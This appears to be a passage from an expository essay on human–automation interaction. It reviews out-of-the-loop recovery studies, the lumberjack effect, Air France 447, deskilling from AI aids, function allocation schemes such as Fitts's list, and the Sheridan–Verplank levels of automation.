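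Even an alert, skilled person needs time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency and no deadline. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers would presumably hurry in an emergency, but putting their hands on the wheel sooner doesn't mean they understand the traffic sooner. It is less clear how far today's partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, takes people out of the loop. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that earlier findings are mixed. Some studies found that drivers had an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as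 in manual driving. Some also found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often.

### Laboratory experiments on recovery

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known experiment on the loss of understanding in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Students did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. There were five conditions: the students decided unaided, the program gave advice, it acted if the student consented, it acted unless the student objected, or it decided alone. The program then failed, and the students had to make the decisions themselves.

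Students who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked by hand, and those who had used partial automation fell in between. The slower students also had poorer situation awareness, in that they knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a long-practised skill, so it separates loss of understanding from loss of skill fairly well. It can't show how experienced operators would have coped, or whether a few extra seconds would matter in their work.

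Later work can easily overturn a single experiment of this kind. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared many more levels of automation in a dynamic control task. Situation awareness and workload both tended to rise with automation, but performance after a failure had almost no consistent relation to situation awareness.

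Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tried to settle the matter in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. They collected 18 experiments that compared at least two *degrees of automation*. In their scheme, a system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage or covers later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

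They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they are identical.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
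|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

If there were no ties, a tau of +0.51 would mean that the more automated of two conditions gave better performance about three times in four, and a tau of −0.34 would mean that it gave worse performance after a failure about two times in three. The result for workload fell just short of statistical significance. More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. Wickens calls this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

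Performance after a failure seemed to drop sharply when the automation went from helping people understand the situation to choosing the action for them. For the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Designers have given this result a lot of weight, but only two of the six experiments measured how well people recovered by hand, and both came from the Berlin group to which Onnasch and one of her co-authors belonged. The boundary fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who still chooses the action has to keep thinking about the situation. But two experiments from one group can't establish that the danger begins there.

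The method also discards the size of each effect, so a delay of one second counts as much as a delay of ten. A tie might mean that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The meta-analysis supports a general tendency, but the results were mixed. Three of the nine experiments on recovery found essentially no relation, and one found a positive relation.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

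Most of those results came from students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone else, and in two of those the military volunteers were not doing work they had trained for. The other two tested airline pilots and air traffic controllers. Only the experiment with controllers measured manual performance after a failure. It found no significant effect, though the 20 controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without one. The meta-analysis therefore had almost no evidence about how professionals recover when automation fails in their own work.

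Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear power station's whole control room. They carried out operating procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system, while a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. Crews with more automation had higher situation awareness, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation will have less workload and lower situation awareness, and will handle the failure worse.

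Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve stuck, but the procedure system kept helping the crew, and more help of that kind could easily make a crew better at managing a faulty valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to switch off the procedure system or make it give wrong advice.

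This seems right as a defence of the lumberjack effect, but it narrows what the effect covers. Many of the cases that worried Bainbridge were plant faults that the automation could not deal with, even though the automation itself had not broken. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that more automation left people less able to handle such a fault, for the crew, plant and tool in their experiment.

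The measure of situation awareness is a bigger weakness. The experimenters asked operators how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Someone who knew the plant well in general could score well without understanding the current emergency. The higher scores are therefore poor evidence that automation made crews more aware of what was happening.

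The experiment also had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a moderate deterioration. As a rough guide, a comparison of two conditions across eight crews has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. Every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so crews might have been expecting a fault by the second or third scenario. Wickens and colleagues added that nobody had measured routine performance, which leaves half of the supposed trade-off untested.

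The crews' own opinions supported the lumberjack effect. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides about four experiments, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report that operators experienced more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, a statistically significant difference. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to measured performance, which didn't get worse. People can be wrong about how well they are doing, but the operators may also have noticed a difficulty that testing eight crews on one kind of fault was not enough to reveal.

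Jamieson and Skraaning argued in the slides that other experiments in the same laboratory had used similar methods and found the expected effects, and that questionnaire scores had changed with the scenario. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their formal reply to Wickens and colleagues, they kept their conclusion that designers lack evidence for applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Expertise could explain the difference between the laboratory and the control room. A student who has learned a task that morning has only the current display to go on, while a licensed operator can reconstruct much of the situation from years of experience with the plant. Teamwork could also help, because one member of a crew may notice what another has missed. But in an earlier experiment with automated procedures, which Jamieson and Skraaning describe in the slides, people worked alone. Automation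 made their routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how they handled failures, so teamwork is unlikely to be the whole explanation. (The slides describe these participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, which makes the experiment hard to use as evidence about expertise.)

The kind of automation may matter more than either. A system that leads a crew through a written procedure displays the steps while the crew stays occupied with the plant, unlike an autopilot that flies for hours and then disconnects. A more convincing test would use more complete automation. The slides describe one from 2009, in which software took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power and operators helped when systems failed. Experts who examined the data flagged 17 of 144 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop. After a closer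 look, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. However, the study was exploratory and varied several other things at once.

Other realistic studies have had mixed results. Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for a nuclear plant and found that the most automated version gave good performance and less mental workload but lower situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning found the opposite for awareness with a similar kind of tool. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues had expert railway signallers work a simulation with three levels of automation. Workload fell as automation increased, even when the experimenters disrupted the service.

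Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that automation can slow or weaken a person's recovery when it fails outright, especially if that person is new to the work. There are too few good tests of experienced crews to say how large the effect is for them. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that a designer can't simply infer the effect from a laboratory result, but they haven't shown that there is no effect.

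### Air France 447

On Air France flight 447, the automation disconnected and left a professional crew to fly by hand. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its final report (2012).

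At 2:10:05 Coordinated Universal Time, the autopilot disconnected after ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The automatic thrust control disconnected soon afterwards. Without reliable airspeed readings, the flight controls also switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

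One co-pilot took the controls at once and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and slowed. The stall warning sounded briefly and then, from 2:10:51, continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The co-pilot mostly kept the nose up, although a pilot must lower it to recover from a stall.

The speed readings were unreliable for only about a minute. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, they were valid at least part of the time, but the aircraft had stalled and was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The software rejected readings of the wings' angle to the air when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and it gave no warning without them. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the angle readings became valid and the warning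 returned, so the right action seemed to set it off. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

The crew noticed the disconnection immediately, and the co-pilot was flying by hand within seconds, so poor attention doesn't explain how this began. Lack of practice explains more. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. An aircraft needs gentler handling in thin air than near the ground, and airline crews get little experience of this because the autopilot normally flies the cruise. The crew also had to understand the state of the flight very quickly, amid changing indications and a series of fault messages. Bainbridge had described almost this position 26 years earlier, in which a person who is out of practice takes over suddenly, with too little information, in conditions that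 need more skill than usual.

Still, the loss of speed readings didn't make the accident inevitable. The BEA had studied 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings on similar aircraft, and those crews kept control. Holding roughly the normal pitch and thrust would have kept flight 447 safe until the readings returned. The accident shows what can happen to a trained crew, but not how often, and we can't separate the effect of lack of practice from the effects of surprise, poor communication in the cockpit or a misleading alarm. Flying the Atlantic by hand would tire crews and cause other accidents, so this accident isn't an argument for doing that.

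### Skill loss with AI aids

The operators Bainbridge described lost skill because the machine did the work. The first good evidence from medicine suggests that people may also lose skill when they still do the work themselves and an AI decision aid only offers advice.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious spots on the video image during a colonoscopy. The clinics then used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could look at how doctors performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations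 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points in three months is surprisingly large, so the result calls for caution as well as concern. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier patients in ways the statistical adjustment missed. The clinics were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, in the second period against 795 in the first, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. If the effect is real, it may be a change of habit more than a loss of ability. Doctors used to a program that marks suspicious spots may search the image less actively when it is off, and they might reverse that habit faster than they could regain a lost skill.

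Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested over-reliance on AI in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which was correct throughout for one group but contained deliberate errors in three of the cases for the other. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent, so being free to reject bad advice and having been warned about it in training weren't enough to protect the doctors. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have with none.

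Bainbridge worried that later generations would never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They then scored 50 per cent on a quiz about what they had used, against 67 per cent for the others. The quiz came soon afterwards and covered a single library, so the result is weak evidence of how AI affects skills over a career. Among the programmers with AI, those who asked it to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have done better anyway.

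## Matching decisions to what people and machines do well

How well a person can take over from automation depends partly on what the designer gave them to do while it was working. Hollnagel describes three rules for dividing the work. Under the *left-over* rule, designers automate everything they can and people do the rest. Under the *compensatory* rule, designers assign each function to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. Under the *complementary* rule, designers divide the work so that people keep their skills and stay in control, even where a machine could do more.

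### Applying the rules to a storm

A designer who followed the left-over rule for a line of thunderstorms would start by automating what software can do, which is to find the flights that will meet the storm, work out routes around it, count the aircraft in each sector and send a route to the cockpit. The traffic manager would be left with the tasks nobody had managed to automate, which have nothing else in common. The manager would have to call crews who refuse their routes, correct bad data, and decide what to do when the storm grows faster than the forecast.

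In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) examined this problem for the US Army, whose air defence crews increasingly supervised automation instead of controlling each engagement themselves. They associate the left-over rule with the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, whose 1970 advice they sum up as "Let the machine do it." The rule's defenders argue that making a machine more reliable often costs less than making a person more reliable.

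Hawley and colleagues object that the job left to operators may be unreasonable. It may involve too much work or too little, or it may consist of tasks that don't fit together, which is harder for a designer to notice. Operators need a coherent job to build a *mental model*, the general knowledge of a system's behaviour that Bainbridge thought they developed by using it. A traffic manager who deals only with refusals and surprises rarely sees how an ordinary reroute works out.

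Under the compensatory rule, the manager has a more sensible job. The software compares hundreds of routes and keeps count of the traffic, because it calculates faster than the manager, who could also get bored. The manager judges whether the forecast still matches what pilots are reporting, and improvises if it doesn't. But the rule treats each function separately and doesn't address whether a manager who never works out a route will still be able to judge one in five years.

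Under the complementary rule, the manager would plan some of the reroutes by hand on ordinary days, while the software checked them for crowding. Hollnagel recommends deliberately giving people and machines overlapping functions, so that either can take on more as conditions change. The drawbacks are that some of the manager's routes will be longer than the software's, and that it must be clear which of them is doing a given job. Hollnagel doesn't specify in his slides how much practice is enough, so a designer who accepts the rule has to find that out.

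Designers rarely get to apply these rules to a whole system, only to the functions that are still undecided. Hawley and colleagues draw on a 1983 account by Robert Bailey, in which management has already decided to automate some functions, perhaps without any analysis. Requirements determine others. For example, nobody would accept a computer that could launch nuclear missiles without human consent. Some functions are too broad to allocate until the designer has broken them into smaller ones.

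### Fitts's list

People usually trace the compensatory rule to a study of air traffic control. In 1950, the US Air Navigation Development Board paid for research on the people who would work in the new national system it was planning. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led a group of ten psychologists, who wrote the first draft of a report over ten days in August. They published the report the following March as *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951).

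To decide what people should do in the future system, they compared people with the machines of the day on eleven points.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognizing patterns | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising and changing procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it |
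| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a principle | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurements. The human eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after they saw their instruments. An autopilot would have reacted much faster. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other statements in the chapter were little better than informed opinion. They called their comparisons a starting point and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later.

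The rest of the chapter is less well known. Fitts and colleagues thought that watching a machine was one of the worst jobs to give a person who has to stay alert. They recommended that machines monitor people instead. For example, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, partly so that people would stay proficient.

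De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that the 1951 report also warned, 32 years before Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose some of their manual skill. The report therefore contained both the most famous compensatory list and views that belong to the complementary rule. Later engineers mostly used the list without the warnings.

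### Objections to the list

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct, but he objected to comparing people and machines at all. He argued that if engineers describe a person's work in terms that suit a machine, they can always build a machine to do it, and the person becomes unnecessary. Jordan thought that people and machines should instead complement each other, working on tasks together. By 1962 Fitts had noticed the same difficulty and considered his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He wrote that if we understood how a person performs a function, we should be able to build a device that does it as well or better, so the human column of the list might only record what psychologists didn't yet understand.

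De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as judgement, that nobody can describe mechanically. Machine learning has weakened this reply, because engineers can now train a program to recognize faces without knowing how people do it. Jordan's worry has become more serious, since the human column can shrink even when psychologists can't explain how people perform the functions in it.

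Harold Price raised a more practical problem in 1985, the lack of data on human performance. A designer can't give a function to the better performer without knowing how well each performs it. Nobody could tell from Fitts's list whether an experienced traffic manager is better than a particular program at noticing that a forecast has gone wrong. To find out, someone would have to record both sets of judgements during the same storms and compare them with the actual weather. If the system doesn't exist yet, the designer can't collect such data without building a simulator.

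Price and others also noticed that the list leaves out functions that people and machines both do well or both do badly. For example, both are bad at predicting a thunderstorm six hours ahead. Giving the job to the better of the two won't make the forecast good enough, and the designer might do more for safety by delaying the decision that depends on it.

Dekker and Woods (2002) raised the most far-reaching objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They criticized methods that treat automation as a substitution, in which a machine takes over one function and everything else stays the same. In their view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so counting who does what misses its main effects. They would instead ask how to make people and automation get along together.

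In the storm example, a designer who thinks of substitution would expect route-finding software to save the manager time. But the manager also learned where the traffic was by searching for gaps in it. With the software, he or she has to learn this some other way, and also learn when to distrust the program's ranking. Airlines might also ask for more reroutes because they are easier to get. The objection is strong because even a designer who was right about all eleven points on the list could be surprised by the job that results.

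It is harder to say what a designer should do instead. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of human-machine teamwork are hard to test and give no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function. They quote Gavan Lintern's argument that researchers who give up on function allocation can't expect engineers to take them seriously. Engineers need a starting point, and a short, memorable list has an advantage over a theory that requires them to consider everything. According to a 1997 review, practitioners still used Fitts's list and its variants more than any other technique.

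De Winter and Dodou go further and defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it is simple, plausible and general, and that it fits how engineers have divided work in aviation, robotics and cars. That fit is weaker support than it looks, because if engineers learned the list as students, their systems would fit it whether or not it was good advice. De Winter and Dodou also summarize the list's main regularity as a rule that a function must be automated if a machine surpasses the person, but this contradicts the 1951 report's own concern about keeping people active.

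Fitts's list is still useful for a first draft, because it will keep a designer from assigning a person to add up sector counts all day. But the list can't show whether anyone could do the resulting job well, so the designer then has to describe the whole job, hour by hour, and make that judgment.

### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings found that engineering students understood the problem better when she asked what kind of thinking a task required and how much uncertainty it involved. She started from three categories that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. *Skill-based* behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious thought. In *rule-based* behaviour, a person follows a stored procedure, as a cook follows a recipe. In *knowledge-based* behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to plan from their understanding of how things work.

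Cummings added a fourth category, *expertise*, which she thinks people gain only by using their knowledge in a wide range of conditions. By her account, a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. She placed the categories on a continuum of rising uncertainty, from skills, where computers have the advantage, to expertise, where people do. The uncertainty may come from outside the system, such as from birds near an airport, or from inside it, such as from a failing sensor, an inconsistent operator or an algorithm that makes random choices.

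Keeping an aircraft at a given height is a skill-based task. The pilot compares the actual height with the intended one and corrects the difference, as an autopilot does. Cummings thinks machines should usually take over such work because people tire, lose concentration and take about half a second to react. But the machine must be able to detect the error it is correcting. Aircraft have gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite navigation, which measure motion far more precisely than a pilot can feel it. In 2014, surgical robots had no sensors of comparable reliability, so surgeons still guided the instruments. A skill-based task is therefore a good candidate for automation if uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable, as with the driverless mining trucks described earlier.

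The difficult part of automating a rule-based task is choosing the right procedure, since a computer can store any number of them. When a warning light comes on, a pilot looks up the right checklist and works through it, but the same alarm may indicate several faults. Cummings would automate such a task if engineers have established and tested the rules and the sensors can show which rule applies. Hawley and colleagues describe what can happen when these conditions are not met. In the wars in Iraq, Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode successfully engaged ballistic missiles, but the system also misclassified some of the objects it tracked, which led to attacks on friendly forces.

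Finding a route around a storm is mostly rule-based too, and Cummings thinks people and computers should share tasks like this. Optimization is brittle, and the "best" route is hard to define when conditions keep changing. Under time pressure, a traffic manager may do better with a good enough route that will still work if the storm moves 20 miles than with the best route for an outdated forecast.

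In knowledge-based tasks, the information is vague and there is no mathematically best answer. Cummings would let computers search, filter and organize the information, but leave the reasoning to people. Her example is a medical program that applied guidelines for treating high blood pressure and let doctors guide it from their own experience. She thought that IBM's Watson, a program then famous for answering quiz questions, didn't do knowledge-based reasoning, because it searched huge databases for answers where there was little uncertainty.

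### The landing on the Hudson

Cummings's main example of knowledge-based behaviour is US Airways flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had to decide whether to glide to an airport or land on the Hudson River. He chose the river, and all 155 people on board survived.

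Cummings attributes the captain's choice to a quick mental simulation. The captain knew the state of the aircraft and the surroundings, and could imagine how each option would turn out. Cummings also gives the automation much of the credit. In her account, the flight control computers trimmed the aircraft, calculated the ideal gliding speed and adjusted the pitch for landing, and a single button sealed the aircraft against water.

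The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (2010) supports only part of this. The crew never pressed the button, because they ran out of time before reaching that part of the checklist. Sullenberger flew the glide by hand, mostly below the recommended speed. The flight control software did keep him from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft. The accident is still a good example of people and automation working together, because the captain chose where to land and the software limited how badly the landing could go wrong.

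It is weaker evidence that such a decision must belong to a person. Part of the decision was calculating which runways were within gliding distance, which software could do if it knew the wind and the aircraft's condition. The captain also had to consider what would happen if he was slightly wrong, since an aircraft that fell short of a runway would have come down on a crowded city. A designer could split this decision by having software show the reachable runways, with a margin of error, and leaving the choice to the crew. Cummings's scheme is more useful when designers apply it to parts of a decision than when they try to label the whole.

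### Sheridan's plot of automation and predictability

In 1992, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, published a similar diagram, which Hollnagel includes in his slides. One axis runs from fully manual to fully automatic. The other is *task entropy*, or how unpredictable the task is. This is closer to environmental uncertainty than to the operator's uncertainty about the automation. Sheridan named each extreme combination.

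| | Completely predictable task | Unpredictable task |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Clockwork | The ultimate robot |
| Fully manual | Menial work | Dignified human work |

Remotely operated arms, supervisory control and the industrial robots of 1992 lay between these extremes. Sheridan and William Verplank observed in 1978 that engineers mostly automate the low-entropy tasks and leave the high-entropy ones to people, as one would also expect from Fitts's list.

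The entropy of a task can change with conditions. Suppose a traffic manager has eight possible routes for each flight. On a clear day, 93 flights in 100 take the usual route and one takes each of the others, so the entropy of the choice is about 0.56 bits. On a stormy day, when each route is equally likely to be the right one, the entropy is 3 bits. A designer who studies only clear days will therefore automate a more predictable choice than the one the manager faces in a storm.

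Sheridan's labels also include a value judgement missing from the other schemes. A person may do predictable work perfectly well by hand, but Sheridan called such work menial and thought that dignity lay in unpredictable work. Many people would disagree, including some who enjoy routine. His plot also has room for a machine that handles unpredictable tasks without help. Cummings put such tasks beyond computers "for now", a judgement that can be checked against progress since 2014.

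### Driverless cars and machine vision since 2014

Cummings wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human vision in many respects, and that driverless cars would have extreme difficulty following a traffic officer's gestures. As evidence, she cited a program that learned from unlabelled images and, she said, recognized cats with only 15.8 per cent accuracy. This slightly misreports the result. Quoc Le and colleagues obtained that figure in 2012 for sorting images into about 20,000 categories, which is much harder than recognizing cats.

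Machine vision has improved greatly since then. In *DINOv3*, Oriane Siméoni and colleagues at Meta (2025) also trained a program on unlabelled images. With a simple classifier added, it assigned about 88 per cent of test images to the correct category out of 1,000. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the earlier figure of 15.8 per cent no longer reflects what machines can recognize.

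Her doubts about driving are also partly out of date. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Waymo's cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the second percentage is imprecise because there were few serious crashes. The cars also drove in mapped parts of mostly warm cities, so the figures are little evidence of how they would do in snow. Even so, vision is no longer a general reason to keep a person at the wheel. In 2019 Waymo had already shown a car obeying a police officer's hand signals, though one success doesn't establish how reliably its cars can do so.

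The reasons for this success fit Cummings's conditions quite well. Waymo made the sensing more reliable by adding radar and laser sensors to the cameras, and it reduced uncertainty by mapping the streets and restricting where the cars could go. When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action in December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but some held up traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. The cars had a suitable rule, but the delays came from uncertainty about applying it and from a plan that relied on people who suddenly had too much to do.

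The order of Cummings's categories has held up less well than her conditions. Rasmussen's categories describe how a person performs a task, and a machine may perform it differently. Most adults drive by habit, but engineers took decades to automate driving. Computers mastered chess much earlier, even though it demands knowledge and planning from a person. Cummings called chess an environment of low uncertainty. A task's category also depends on who performs it. As Hawley and colleagues observe, a beginner may have to follow a rule consciously to do what an experienced operator does automatically. A designer should therefore give more weight to Cummings's questions about sensors and uncertainty than to whether a task feels skilled or thoughtful to the people who do it now.

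### Function allocation in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators still have to decide whether a proposed division of work between people and machines is safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on this division, known as function allocation, is based mainly on research it published in 1983. To find out whether better methods had appeared since, members of its staff screened 8,729 publications and kept 123. They reported the results in a preprint, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

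About 39 per cent of the publications used only qualitative methods, such as descriptive criteria and discussions with experts. Another 24 per cent used quantitative methods, often with a model or simulation, and 27 per cent mixed the two. Dickerson and colleagues found no significant tendency for the quantitative methods to be newer. So the field has not shifted steadily from judgement to calculation, and Price's complaint about missing data still seems fair. Dickerson and colleagues hope that simplified control room simulators, which people without a licence can learn to use, will produce more data.

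Few of the publications mentioned Fitts's list, but many followed its reasoning. Nearly all that discussed how to keep people involved assigned routine work to machines and decisions to people. A few recommended leaving tasks with people when uncertainty or complexity was high, which agrees with Cummings. This consensus is not strong evidence that people decide better, because much of the literature is decades old. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that AI now sometimes equals or exceeds people at tasks once thought uniquely human. They also left out research on driving, where some of the clearest recent changes have occurred.

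New reactor designs complicate the choice further because some functions need neither a person nor a computer. Dickerson and colleagues describe what happens when a tube bursts in a steam generator. Automation normally shuts the reactor down, with the operator as a backup. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, though software could take over some of those steps. Meanwhile, water circulates through the core on its own and cools it, because warm water rises.

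Fitts's two columns list what people and machines do well, and leave out cooling by convection, which doesn't tire or misread a sensor. But convection can still fail if a maintenance worker has left the wrong valve closed, and the operator has to understand the cooling well enough to notice that it isn't working.

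## Levels of automation and levels of delegation

People and computers share many decisions, although Fitts's list gives each function to one or the other. A computer may find the options and leave a person to choose, or choose an option and wait for consent. Researchers usually describe such arrangements as levels of automation. They first used one scale for the whole job and later gave each stage of a decision its own level. Miller describes the arrangements as delegation, which lets a designer specify the task and its resources as well as the level of automation.

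### Ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control remote vehicles that search for and recover underwater objects. Nobody could yet build a robot that did such work alone, but murky water and delayed signals made it hard for an operator to guide every movement of a mechanical arm. As a compromise, a computer could control the arm for short periods. Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing a system that let an operator program an arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, start the sequence with one button, and take back control by moving a stick.

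Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways to divide a decision between the operator and the computer.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has decided | Decide everything |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choose one |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Do it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
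| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Veto |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Read the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know | Wait to hear |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Wait to hear |

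At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. The difference matters most when the person is busy. Suppose a gap in a line of storms closes, 30 flights need new routes within ten minutes, and the traffic manager can judge one route a minute. At level 5, ten flights get their routes in time and the other 20 keep flying towards the storm. At level 6, all 30 get routes in time, but the manager has judged only ten of them. Level 5 is safer if a bad route is more dangerous than a late one. Otherwise, level 6 is safer.

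From level 6 to level 7, the manager loses the power to veto the computer's action and is only told about it afterwards. The manager may still be able to redirect a flight after reading the report, but the aircraft may already have turned.

From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without consent, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. This affects how well the person can predict the computer later. A manager at level 7 can't foresee an individual route any better than one at level 9, but sees every result and can gradually learn how the software tends to choose routes. A manager at level 9 sees only the routes that the software reports, which may be unrepresentative.

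### A level for each stage

A single number can't describe software that gathers weather data without help but leaves the choice of route to a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore gave each of four stages its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Onnasch and colleagues later used the same stages in their meta-analysis. In the storm example, the software would collect radar images and aircraft positions, predict which flights will meet the storm, pick a route for each and send it to the cockpit. A designer could automate some of these stages heavily and others lightly.

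The ten levels apply most directly to choosing an action. When gathering information, software at a low level of automation might highlight the flights that need attention and leave the others on the screen. At a higher level it would remove the others, and the manager might never notice if it also removed a flight that needed attention. For carrying out an action, Parasuraman and colleagues gave the example of a photocopier, which may leave the user to sort and staple the pages or do some of that work itself.

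To choose a level of automation for a stage, the designer proposes one and asks how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skills, and whether it would lead to complacency, or over-reliance. If these effects are unacceptable, the designer tries another level. Otherwise, the designer considers how reliable the automation is, how risky its decisions are and how easily it will fit with other systems.

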